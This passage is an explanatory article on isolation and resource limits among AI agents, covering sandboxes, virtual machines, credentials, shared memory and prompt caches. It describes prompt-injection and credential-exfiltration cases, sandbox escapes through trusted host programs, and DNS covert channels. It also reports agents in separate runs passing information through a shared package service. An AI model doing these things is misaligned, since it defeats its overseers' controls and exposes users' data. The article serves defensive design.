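# Isolation between AI agents and the enforcement of their resource limits

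## What isolation and resource limits mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a mail client or a payment service. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or act on shared resources. Isolation means that one agent can affect another only through the channels, and to the extent, that the design permits. Resource limits cap each agent's use of shared resources such as processor time, memory, requests to the model and money.

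Isolating programs and limiting their resources have been problems since the first time-sharing computers, which ran several people's programs side by side. Much of the current work on agents adapts solutions developed for operating systems then. Agents add a new difficulty because they take instructions in ordinary language and cannot reliably tell those instructions from other text they read.

### How an agent works

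The model in an agent only turns text into more text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop around it. A program often called the harness waits for an event, such as an incoming message. It assembles a text from the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the request. The model reads this text and returns the next step. If that step is a tool call, the harness parses it, runs the tool with the arguments the model chose, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

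The model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Because the window is finite, long-running agents also keep a memory, usually files or a database, and load parts of it back when they seem relevant. The harness puts the owner's instructions and a stranger's web page into the same context window, with only labels and formatting to tell them apart. The model can affect the outside world, including files and bank accounts, only through tool calls that ordinary code executes.

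Agents can also hand work to one another. An orchestrator divides a task and gives the parts to sub-agents, each of which runs its own loop with its own context window and tools. Their results come back to the orchestrator as more text. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) note in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that this arrangement allows central policy enforcement and privilege separation, but also concentrates authority, so an attacker who controls the orchestrator can influence every agent beneath it.

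A firm might use three agents to handle its bills. The planner, or orchestrator, takes requests from staff and hands out the work. The reader opens outside mail and web pages and reports what they contain. The payer can send money. All three use one account with a model provider, so they share one allowance of requests and one bill.

The firm has a good reason to split the work this way. In its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a proposed rule that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The reader is exposed to untrusted content, while the payer has access to private data and can communicate externally. But the rule applies to each agent separately. If the payer follows every instruction in the reader's messages,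 the pair again combines all three. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call security in such systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally divide protection into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Baek and colleagues keep that division for agents, but within integrity they distinguish between the integrity of goals, memory and authorised actions.

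In the firm, secrecy means that the payer's bank credentials never enter the reader's context, since anything there could end up in a web request or a reply to a stranger. Integrity means that text in an outside email cannot determine whom the payer pays, whether it arrives in a message or through a memory file that both agents use. Availability means that the payer can still work on payroll day even if the reader is stuck repeating searches or is halfway through a ten-thousand-page attachment.

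Resource limits are the part of isolation that protects availability. Baek and colleagues class resource exhaustion as a threat to availability, and they include computation, memory, the context window and quotas with outside services among the resources an attacker can use up. The problem is worse for agents than for ordinary software because a single input can set off many rounds of reasoning and tool use. A rate limit caps use per unit of time, while a budget caps the total for a task, however long it takes. Both also help against denial of wallet, an attack that runs up the victim's bill instead of stopping the service.

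A limit isolates agents only if it applies to each of them separately. Suppose the provider allows the firm's account 100 requests a minute. That cap limits how fast the firm can spend, but the reader can still use all 100 requests and leave none for the payer. If the firm caps the reader at 60 and the planner at 20, at least 20 remain for the payer whatever the other two do. This wastes some capacity, because the reader has to stop at 60 even when the payer is idle.

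Failures of integrity can turn into failures of availability without any attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents a study by the Gradient Institute and describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts, and the remaining agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and recently been corrupted. The whole group then turned to recovering the list, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

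### Bounded influence instead of silence

Cutting every channel between the agents would prevent all of this and would also make them useless to one another. The payer has to learn the amount and the due date from somewhere. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, put the aim as follows: one agent's message should remain "a bounded contribution" and should not become an unverified control signal for the others. They make this more exact by attaching a contract to every interface between components:

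Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ)

Here *i* labels the interface, and the four entries define the trust, authority, capability and state allowed across it. A transfer across the interface violates isolation only when its effective attributes exceed the contract. "Effective" presumably refers to how the message works on arrival, whatever its label. For example, a message marked "report" has the effective authority of an order if the payer carries it out as one.

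Jing and colleagues leave the four terms fairly general, so applying them takes some interpretation. Say the reader sends the payer this message: "Invoice 4471 from Harlow Paper, €1,840, due 30 June." A reasonable contract for the interface might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Within bounds | Out of bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | An unverified claim from outside mail | The payer takes the amount as confirmed because it came from inside the firm |
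| Authority | A report for the payer to check | An order to pay, or a statement that the planner has approved |
| Capability | A lookup of the supplier and a draft payment | A transfer to a bank account that the firm has not approved |
| State | A new entry for this one invoice | A change to the supplier's stored bank details, which would redirect later payments |

Suppose the email was a forgery that also announced new bank details, and the payer sends the money to that account and saves the details for next time. Jing and colleagues locate the fault by following the chain of transfers to find the earliest interface where a contract was broken. They call this the primary boundary and treat later violations as propagation. In the firm's case, the primary boundary depends on the reader's wording. If the reader passed the details on as a claim made in the email, it kept to its contract, and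 the first violation came when the payer treated the claim as fact. If the reader dropped the attribution and told the payer to use the new account, the first violation was between the outside world and the reader. In either case, a check on the payer's side could have stopped the payment.

The contract is a specification and includes no procedure for measuring how much trust or authority an English sentence effectively carries. Jing and colleagues concede that the field still lacks stable abstractions for authority, trust and privilege across whole workflows. Capability and state are easier to check, because ordinary code can compare an account number with a list of approved suppliers and refuse to overwrite the supplier's record.

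### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

The firm could write into the payer's instructions that it must never pay out more than €5,000 a day, but that would only be a request. The model processes the instruction along with everything else in its context window, and a later passage may have more influence on its output. Pirch and colleagues describe such written guidance as "suggestions as opposed to direct enforcement mechanisms".

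To enforce the limit, the firm has to check each payment call after the harness parses it but before the harness runs it. A few lines of code can add up the day's payments and refuse the call if it would take the total over 5,000, whatever an email says. The Frontier Model Forum calls such checks deterministic controls and recommends placing them outside the agent's reasoning loop. It contrasts them with probabilistic controls, such as classifiers trained to recognise attacks, which lower an attacker's success rate without guaranteeing that an attack will fail.

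Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions in the prompt shape only what the model tries to do. A rule can deny a tool outright, which removes it from the model's context, or leave the tool available and block particular calls when the model attempts them.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested coding agents on software repair under caps on tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure and charge for text. It varied the enforced cap independently of whether the agent was told its budget, and it included a placebo sentence that carried no information. Tighter caps lowered the share of problems the agents solved. Under a cap, telling the agent its budget had no more effect than the placebo. The placebo raised the success rate by 7.2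 points over saying nothing, probably because any added sentence shifts the model's output a little. Without a cap, agents that were told their budget spent modestly less. A stated budget may therefore have some influence, but a firm could not rely on it as a ceiling, especially when an attacker supplies part of the text the agent reads.

Putting a rule into code is not enough if the agent can interfere with that code. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four controlled file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text. An operating system would separate the two, so that a fault in the code that handles untrusted input cannot disable the code that guards the files. All four agents also put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context and did not deliberately separate one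 tool's output from the next tool's input.

Code can also enforce only limits that can be written as precise rules. It can easily check "at most €5,000 a day, to suppliers on this list", but "do not pay suspicious invoices" requires judgement from a model or a person. The Frontier Model Forum accepts probabilistic controls partly because deterministic ones alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness.

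### One owner or several

The firm controls all three of its agents, which puts it in an unusually strong position. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources sorts multi-agent systems by who governs them. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect, monitor and intervene on each. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment on agreed terms, with common infrastructure for identity, messaging and monitoring. Open environments have no central authority.

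Suppose Harlow Paper now deploys a billing agent that negotiates due dates with the payer. The firm can no longer inspect or reconfigure everything that talks to its payer. If the two companies have an agreement, it can require each side to apply certain controls and share monitoring data. Without one, according to the Department's study, the firm can either restrict its own agent to narrow tasks or deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The infrastructure for the second option is not yet widely established.

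Motives can also differ when agents belong to different companies. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish cooperative systems from mixed-motive ones, in which agents may pursue competing objectives. The firm's reader could endanger the payer by making a mistake or being hijacked by an outsider, whereas Harlow's agent might press for earlier payment while working exactly as its owner intends. The firm cannot put another company's agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. It can enforce limits only at the boundary of its own system, by refusing messages, capping the number of requests it answers and restricting what the payer does in response.

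### The state of research and guidance

Research has concentrated on other boundaries. Jing and colleagues surveyed work available up to June 2026 and found relatively mature benchmarks for attacks that arrive through user input or through outside content such as web pages. They judged work on isolation between agents, checks on execution, and recovery from corrupted stored state to be less systematic.

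Most of the attack studies and benchmarks that Baek and colleagues counted also tested single agents. Of 22 attack studies that released code, data or similar material, 16 tested single agents and six tested multi-agent systems. Ten of the 11 benchmarks they examined were for single agents. Only seven of the 22 studies evaluated a defence. In their map of threats, the evidence on sandbox escape and on inputs that trap an agent in endless reasoning comes only from single agents. They caution that these figures describe their selection and not the whole field.

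Published guidance is also thin, though perhaps not as thin as one paper's abstract suggests. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 security frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. The abstract states that no framework covers a majority of any category, but the paper's own scores contradict this. The best-scoring framework, from the Agentic Security Initiative of the software-security foundation OWASP, gets at least a 2 on 65.3% of all the threats, so it must cover more than half of at least one category.

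The scores do support the weaker finding that no category averages as high as 1.6 across all 16 frameworks. Even this calls for some caution, since a generative model produced the initial list of about 1,700 candidate threats and a single certified professional did the first expert review. The gap looks clearer for resource limits, because the exploitation of resource constraints is one of five threats that received the minimum score under every framework. Nguyen and colleagues also observe that the 2023 guidelines on secure AI development from the British, American and other national cyber agencies do not address denial of wallet.

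## How sandboxes separate agents' code, files and networks

Sandboxes separate agents from one another only if each agent has its own. If the firm runs its planner, reader and payer agents in one sandbox, a script the reader starts can open any file the payer can open.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) divides a sandbox's job between two boundaries. The host boundary protects the host machine's files and programs. The network boundary keeps data from leaving the sandbox and the agent from attacking outsiders. Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary at both boundaries, since the damage is the same whether an attacker hijacked the agent or the model made a mistake.

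### One file and one web request

Suppose the reader receives an attached invoice and runs a script to extract the text. The script also tries to open the file that holds the payer's bank credentials and to fetch a web page. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can operate the disk and the network card, so the script has to make requests to the kernel, called system calls, for both steps. Without a sandbox, the kernel checks only whether the user account may read the file. If all three agents run under one account, the script can open the file, and the web request also succeeds.

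An operating-system sandbox runs the script on the same kernel but gives that kernel more rules to apply. Bubblewrap, on Linux, starts the script with a view of the disk that contains only chosen folders. The call fails because the credentials file does not exist in that view. Seatbelt, on macOS, attaches a policy to the process, and the kernel refuses the call because the policy excludes that path. For the web request, the sandbox can block direct connections and allow traffic only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime works this way, with a proxy that filters requests by domain.

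*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that splits the checks between the kernel and a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces rules known in advance, such as which folders a script may read. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on runtime details, such as the destination of a connection. It copies the requested address, checks the copy and uses it to connect, so the script cannot substitute another address after the check.

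A container packages a program with its own file tree and libraries. If an agent's script tries to open a credentials file, the host's kernel still handles the call, but it looks up the path in the container's tree, where the file is absent unless someone has mounted it. If the script makes a web request, the request leaves through the container's private network interface and the host's kernel forwards it. A plain container does not restrict the destination, so the firm running the agent would have to add a filter.

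In both designs, all the agents on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel bug that a script can trigger may expose the host and every other agent. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reviews seven container-escape flaws from 2022 to 2024. At least one was in the program that starts containers, so the firm has to trust that program as well as the kernel. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a competing design based on virtual machines.

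gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the script and the host's. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process. When the script tries to open the credentials file, gVisor redirects the call to the Sentry, which carries out the call's logic itself. gVisor's documentation stresses that the Sentry never passes the script's calls through to the host kernel. For files outside the sandbox it relies on a companion process, the Gofer, which can reach the host folders that the operator has chosen. The Gofer used to open and read those files on the Sentry's behalf. In current versions, according to Edera's documentation, it gives the Sentry handles to them and the Sentry reads the files directly, which is faster but brings the Sentry into closer contact with the host's file system.

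The Sentry also has its own network stack, so it handles the protocols for the web request, and the host transmits the resulting packets. The Sentry still makes some calls to the host kernel, but a filter allows only a limited set. To escape the sandbox, an attacker would therefore normally need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry can reach.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, and a virtual disk. The guest kernel handles the script's call itself, searching the virtual disk and finding no credentials. For the web request, the guest kernel builds the packets and passes them to a virtual network card. Software on the host collects them and sends them on. A filter on the host keeps working even if the script has taken over the guest kernel.

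The agents now share the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. A flaw in the hypervisor would expose the host and every guest. On Linux the hypervisor is often KVM, which is part of the host kernel, so Moore and Zenla count that whole kernel among the trusted parts. The script can reach much less of it than it could from a container, however. (Hardware-encrypted virtual machines address the opposite danger, a host that reads its guests' memory.)

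Sandboxes with separate kernels can still affect each other through the host kernel. In *Locked In, Leaked Out*, Anjali and Swift (2025) ran two copies of the same workload side by side and recorded which host kernel locks both copies took. A lock lets only one program at a time change a piece of kernel data, so one program can delay another when both need the same lock. While creating files, two containers shared an average of 15.67 locks. Two virtual machines running under Firecracker, a stripped-down system that Amazon uses for its Lambda service, shared an average of 1.67, mainly in the host's memory management and file-system journal.

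Anjali and Swift also ran up to seven disruptive neighbours alongside a program that kept allocating memory. The neighbours slowed the program in a container and under gVisor, but made no difference under Firecracker once the virtual machine had claimed its memory. The reader's runaway script could therefore slow the payer even if it couldn't read any of the payer's files. Linux's cgroups, which cap each container's memory and processor time, do not fully prevent this, because the delay comes from waiting for shared data and can occur even when no resource is in short supply.

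### What each design costs

Two sets of start-up times are available, and they differ a good deal.

| Design | What agents still share | What a flaw there could expose | Start-up in Wang and Zheng | Start-up in Moore and Zenla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-system sandbox | Host kernel | The host and every agent on it | About 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | – |
| Container (Docker) | Host kernel and container software | The host and every container | About 300 ms | 572 ms |
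| gVisor | The part of the host kernel that the Sentry uses | The host, if the Sentry also has a flaw | About 200 ms | 684 ms |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | Hypervisor, including the host kernel under KVM | The host and every guest | About 100 ms | 2,422 ms |

The Firecracker times differ mostly because they cover different steps. *Firecracker* (2020), its design paper, reports less than 125 ms from start to application code, with under 5 MB of extra memory per virtual machine. Moore and Zenla timed the whole startup, until a container was running inside the virtual machine. The two lists also rank Docker and gVisor in opposite orders, so I would not read much into differences of a few hundred milliseconds.

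How much a sandbox slows an agent depends on what the agent does. Wang and Zheng found that a database handled as many requests in Sandlock as with no sandbox, and about 76% as many in Docker. When Sandlock's supervisor had to check each network message, a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. In Moore and Zenla's web-server test, gVisor took 220 ms and Docker took 15 ms. But an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to opening a connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads, while each model call took 500 to 3,000 ms.

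Start-up time matters more when every command gets a fresh sandbox. At 30 commands a minute, Docker's 572 ms start-up would take up 17 seconds of each minute, while Sandlock's 6 ms would take up less than a fifth of a second. Keeping one sandbox open for a whole session avoids most of this delay, but anything a bad command leaves behind is still there when the next command runs.

Loading packages into a sandbox can take much longer than creating it. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three Python packages from an image not stored on the host. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with a package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

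One snapshot with every package would be slow to restore, so Sivaraman and colleagues keep several small ones and choose among them by estimated start-up time:

T(r, c) = t_base + α · (size of snapshot c) + (time to load what request r needs and c lacks)

The measured fixed time, t_base, was 0.32 seconds, and α was 0.0031 seconds per megabyte. A 200 MB snapshot takes about 0.94 seconds, plus the time for any missing packages. Some packages may be missing because agents decide what they need as they go. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Each request still runs in its own container, which the system destroys afterwards, so the system achieves this speed without letting agents share live memory.

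### Three designs at one company

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains why the company uses three of these designs in three products. Its rule is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent.

When Claude runs code in the chat service claude.ai, the code runs on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. The user's machine is not at risk, but Anthropic has to protect its infrastructure and protect customers from one another. This setup makes the agent less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

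Claude Code works on a developer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox lets the agent read files and write within the project folder, and blocks network access by default. After this change, permission prompts fell by 84%.

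The 84% counts interruptions, not prevented attacks, but it still improves security if people look harder at the prompts that remain. The weak point is a privileged process outside the sandbox, which decides for each command whether to enforce the restrictions. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command without them. Many developers do not use a sandbox at all. Fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey used one, although Prasakis recruited them informally, through personal contacts and university forums.

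Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine because it is for office workers, and Anthropic does not expect them to judge shell commands. The user chooses a folder to share, and can make it read-only or allow changes but no deletions. Only that folder and Cowork's own settings folder are visible from inside the virtual machine; the rest of the host is not. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a token with narrower rights that Anthropic can revoke separately.

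The agent's loop originally ran inside this virtual machine too, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop out and left code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the code can access, but it gives no measurements.

An internal exercise at Anthropic gives a strong reason to keep credentials outside the sandbox. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Since the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have stopped this, by putting the credentials out of reach and blocking the outgoing request. The firm could likewise keep its payer's bank credentials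 in a small program outside the sandbox, which would attach them to payment requests that pass its checks.

### Allowed addresses as grants

Most agents need some network access, and the usual way to limit it is an allowlist of domains. The firm might let its reader contact only the online service where suppliers upload their invoices. But this allowlist permits everything the service offers, so the reader could still upload data to a stranger's account there.

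In Anthropic's Cowork, a network filter that checked only the destination of requests let a user's files be sent to Anthropic's own service under another account's key. Cowork cannot run without that service, so Anthropic could not remove its address from the filter's list of allowed destinations. Instead, it added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the service and passes only requests carrying the token issued for that session. The proxy also blocks headers that would cause the server to fetch data from elsewhere.

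Anthropic placed the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The drawback is presumably that the proxy depends on the guest kernel staying intact. Anthropic also says that its standard components, including the hypervisor and gVisor, held up, but the filter it had written itself failed.

Sandlock can apply narrower rules that specify a web request's method and path as well as its host. The firm could allow its reader to download from the invoice service and refuse every upload. To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt it, so programs in the sandbox must accept a certificate issued by the sandbox's operator. Without one, the proxy can filter encrypted traffic only by address. A path rule also can't distinguish between accounts, since two customers may use the same path with different keys.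 If uploads are necessary, the firm would still need to check the token, as Anthropic does.

Domain names create further problems. *Tracekit Box* lists several known gaps, including that name lookups can serve as a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant for communication. A name can also point to a machine on the internal network, or its address can change between the check and the connection. Sandlock closes this last gap by resolving each allowed name once, at the start, and keeping that address fixed. As a result, it cannot support wildcard rules that cover every subdomain of a site.

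### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

A sandbox restricts an agent's own processes, but not the programs outside the sandbox that later open the agent's files. On a developer's machine, many programs open these files automatically, and some of the files are settings that determine which commands a program runs.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes boundary failures in four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe. Five of the seven reports listed in the paper led to fixes. Google rated the two on Antigravity as difficult to exploit and downgraded them. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring this kind of handover, but the vendors' patches suggest the problem is real.

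A stronger wall does not help much here. If a virtual machine shares a folder with the host, programs on the host can read whatever the agent puts in it. The repair has to cover the files and their readers. Cohen and colleagues recommend treating any settings file that can start a program as sensitive, and requiring explicit approval before an agent creates or changes one. Helper programs that act on the agent's files should run under the agent's own restrictions where possible. The agent should also have no access to privileged background services on the host unless it needs them. (Services that several sandboxes can reach create a similar path between agents.)

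Another fix is to delay the agent's changes. Sandlock can capture all of a program's writes in a separate layer, show the host the result, and then apply or discard it. *Tracekit Box* returns changes to the host one file at a time, with a decision on each. Both depend on the quality of the review, and a person who approves hundreds of files will probably tire, as Claude Code's users did. Rules that single out settings files would reduce the number of decisions.

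Security also depends on when an agent loads a project's settings. Claude Code used to load them before asking whether the user trusted the folder, which created vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed these by loading the settings only after the user had agreed.

### Isolation and visibility

Companies often run endpoint detection software, which monitors the processes on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can monitor an agent in an operating-system sandbox much like any other program, but it cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single process. Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

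Moore and Zenla's design restores some of the host's view into each virtual machine. A small monitoring process inside the machine reports events to the host, which also independently observes processor use, memory and network traffic. If the monitoring process stops responding, the host shuts the machine down. An intruder who controls the machine might still send false reports, but could not hide its network traffic from the host. In *Sandboxing and AI* (2026), an overview of the field, security engineer Ashley Kingscote prefers several nested layers with monitoring throughout. Kingscote expects the hard part to become processing millions of early warning signals fast enough to act on them.

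### Permitted actions that do not suit the task

Aravind (2026) points out in *AgentWall* that a command run inside a container can still be the wrong one, because containers and virtual machines restrict the environment without any information about what the user wanted. Aravind's tool intercepts each action an agent proposes and allows it, denies it or refers it to the user. The check took about 0.2 ms on average and gave the intended answer in 13 of 14 test cases. In the other case, it refused to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user, because a rule compared only the beginning of the path. Fourteen cases chosen by Aravind are weak evidence of how the tool would perform against an attacker. Its rules also rely on paths, commands and destinations, which are only rough signs of whether an action suits the task.

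Splitting the task between sandboxes gives some protection. Wang and Zheng connect several sandboxes in a pipeline, so the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access cannot open private files. They caution that the pipeline limits what each stage can do but leaves the content passing between stages unchecked. The firm's payer could run in its own virtual machine, connect only to the bank and hold a valid session token, and still pay a forged invoice because the reader reported it as genuine.

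## Shared services, memory and caches that still connect agents

Even if the firm gives its planner, reader and payer separate virtual machines, the three agents may still install software from the same package server, save files in the same project folder, search the same long-term memory and send prompts to the same model server. One agent may be able to notice changes that another makes in these shared services. In 2026, agents in separate runs at OpenAI exchanged information through a package service that they all accessed with the same credential.

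According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI first removed the shared credential from new research workloads and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make to the service. It then began rebuilding the surrounding environment. High-risk or untrusted model code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster of machines, limit where that code can connect, so its connections should still be restricted if one layer fails. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that the code can still reach.

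Without that last change, stronger sandboxes and firewalls would not be enough. Once agents reach the service, only its own rules limit what they can do there, as with an allowed domain.

### Credentials and package servers

A service that receives the same credential from three agents cannot tell them apart. It has to give all three the rights of whichever agent needs the most, and its log records all their actions under one name. If the planner and the reader share an account on a file server, the reader can open or overwrite the planner's files. The firm also can't revoke the reader's access without locking out the planner.

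FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends a separate service account for each type of agent, with no shared credentials. That would separate the reader from the payer, but two copies of the reader working on different suppliers' mail would still share an account. To separate runs, the firm would need to issue a credential for each one and cancel it when the run ends.

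Giving each agent its own credentials mostly adds administrative work. Three agents that use the same six services need 18 credentials instead of six, and someone has to set the rights on each. FINOS lists operational complexity and slower workflows among the drawbacks of isolation. Separate credentials also do little if their rights are too broad, since two agents with their own accounts can still exchange files anywhere both have write access.

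A package mirror is a local copy of public software packages that lets agents install software without contacting the internet. If agents can also upload to it, one agent can leave a file for another to find, or replace a package that another agent will install and run inside its own sandbox. The usual fix is to give agents read-only access and let a separate, trusted process add packages.

Agents then have to wait when they need something new, and the sessions Sivaraman and colleagues recorded suggest this is common. A mirror that fetches missing packages on request avoids the wait, but one agent's request changes what the mirror holds, and another agent may notice the change because a package arrives faster.

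### Shared workspaces

Agents can use a folder to share work without being told that it is shared. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) placed four agents in a simulated world with a scratch store for temporary notes, which nobody had described as shared. The agents found and used one another's results within 20 steps.

The agents wrote notes just as often when no other agent could see the store, so this does not show that they wrote them for one another. Under one version of the instructions, GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 worlds where it was shared and all 50 where it was private. Agents probably write notes for their own use, and other agents come across them. The intention makes little difference to isolation, because the information crosses the boundary either way.

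The study recommends giving each agent a separate store unless the designer intends agents to share one. For shared stores, it recommends namespaces, which are named areas with their own access rules, and a log of who wrote what. The firm could let the reader agent write to a folder of extracted invoices that the payer agent can only read, and block the reader from seeing the payer's working files. But the payer could then no longer correct a misread amount in place. It would have to keep its own copy or send the invoice back.

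### Long-term memory

Many agents keep their long-term memory in a vector store. The store saves each note with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and it answers a query with the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's. This comparison doesn't take into account which agent owns a note, so if all three agents write to one store, the reader's search for "Harlow Paper" may return the payer's note about Harlow's bank account.

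Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, state the rule that such a store should follow:

w ∈ r ⇒ auth(a, s, G)

A search may return a note only if the policy allows the requesting agent to see notes with that note's scope. The scope might be one agent, a group of agents or the whole customer account.

They tested the rule on MemClaw, their own commercial memory service, with four groups of six agents. One agent in each group wrote two secrets, one for its group and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, making 192 searches. Under the rule, 28 searches should have found the secret and 164 should not have. The service returned the secret in 72 of those 164 searches (43.9%) and missed it in four of the 28 permitted ones.

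These searches used a key with rights over the whole customer account and relied on a filter to select the correct group. A second test of the same service found no leaks in 80 searches from outside the group, so the 43.9% is probably not a general leakage rate.

A clearer fault appeared when an agent fetched a note directly by its identifier. The service had already identified the agent, but the code for this request checked only the customer account, so an agent without the right to read other groups' notes could fetch them. The operator corrected the check a day after the measurement. In a repeat test, all 36 attempts by agents without that right failed, and all 36 by agents with it succeeded.

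A rule that holds for most requests can thus fail completely on one that a programmer overlooked. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a memory tool called AgentMemory failed the benchmark's test of isolation between users. According to a later bug report, the tool's shared search function did not filter results by agent.

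Notes that the system derives from other notes need the same protection as the originals. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a background step that extracted facts from agents' notes and saved them without an owner. The system shared ownerless notes with everyone, so extracting a private fact made it public. The developers caught this before it affected any outside user and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the original note. Making ownerless notes unreadable by default would also help, because the same mistake would then make a fact unavailable instead of leaking it.

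*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on simulated users in which any one of three measures blocked leaks from a pooled store: dividing the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result before it entered the agent's context. Dividing the store seems the most robust choice for the payer's notes, because a search of the reader's store cannot return them even if someone forgets the filter.

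Shared memory also affects integrity, because a false note can influence other agents long after the agent that wrote it has stopped. Jing and colleagues observe that undoing these effects is much harder than in a single-agent system. Recording each note's author and sources helps. In MemClaw, Margalit and colleagues traced all 50 chains of four linked notes back to their origin, identifying the correct author at each step.

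Corrections were less reliable. When the service accepted two contradictory notes, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But a check for duplicates had already rejected 206 of 400 attempted writes. Some of the rejected notes were true duplicates, and the study could not fully separate them from contradictions worded almost identically. At the firm, if the reader saved "Invoice 4471 is due 30 June" and the payer then tried to save "Invoice 4471 is due 30 July", the check could reject the second note as a duplicate.

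### What separate memory costs

Separating memory makes agents less useful to one another. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, compared agents that could only exchange messages with agents that also had private and shared memory. The memory made their work more complete by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. It also raised the rate at which information became visible to the wrong parties, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%.

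Filtering may preserve more of the benefit. *AgentLeak* (2026) examined 4,979 recorded runs with five models in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Shared memory and messages between agents together had a violation rate of 57.8%, compared with 27.2% for final outputs, so a firm that checks only final outputs would miss much of the leakage. In a separate trial, a prototype filter reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% but lowered task success by 4.7 points.

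The two drawbacks are not directly comparable because the benchmarks use different tasks and measures. A filter can also fail to recognise some sensitive text. It would be sensible for the firm to keep bank details in a store that only the payer can reach, and to filter what the agents put into common memory.

### The model server's prompt cache

Agents with separate files and memory can still affect each other through the server that runs the model. Before answering, the model must process the whole prompt, which produces a large set of intermediate results called the KV cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse those results and answer sooner.

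*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how servers find the text they can reuse. They cut each prompt into blocks of equal length and use a hash function *H*, which turns any input into a short label:

h₀ = H(tokens in block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j)

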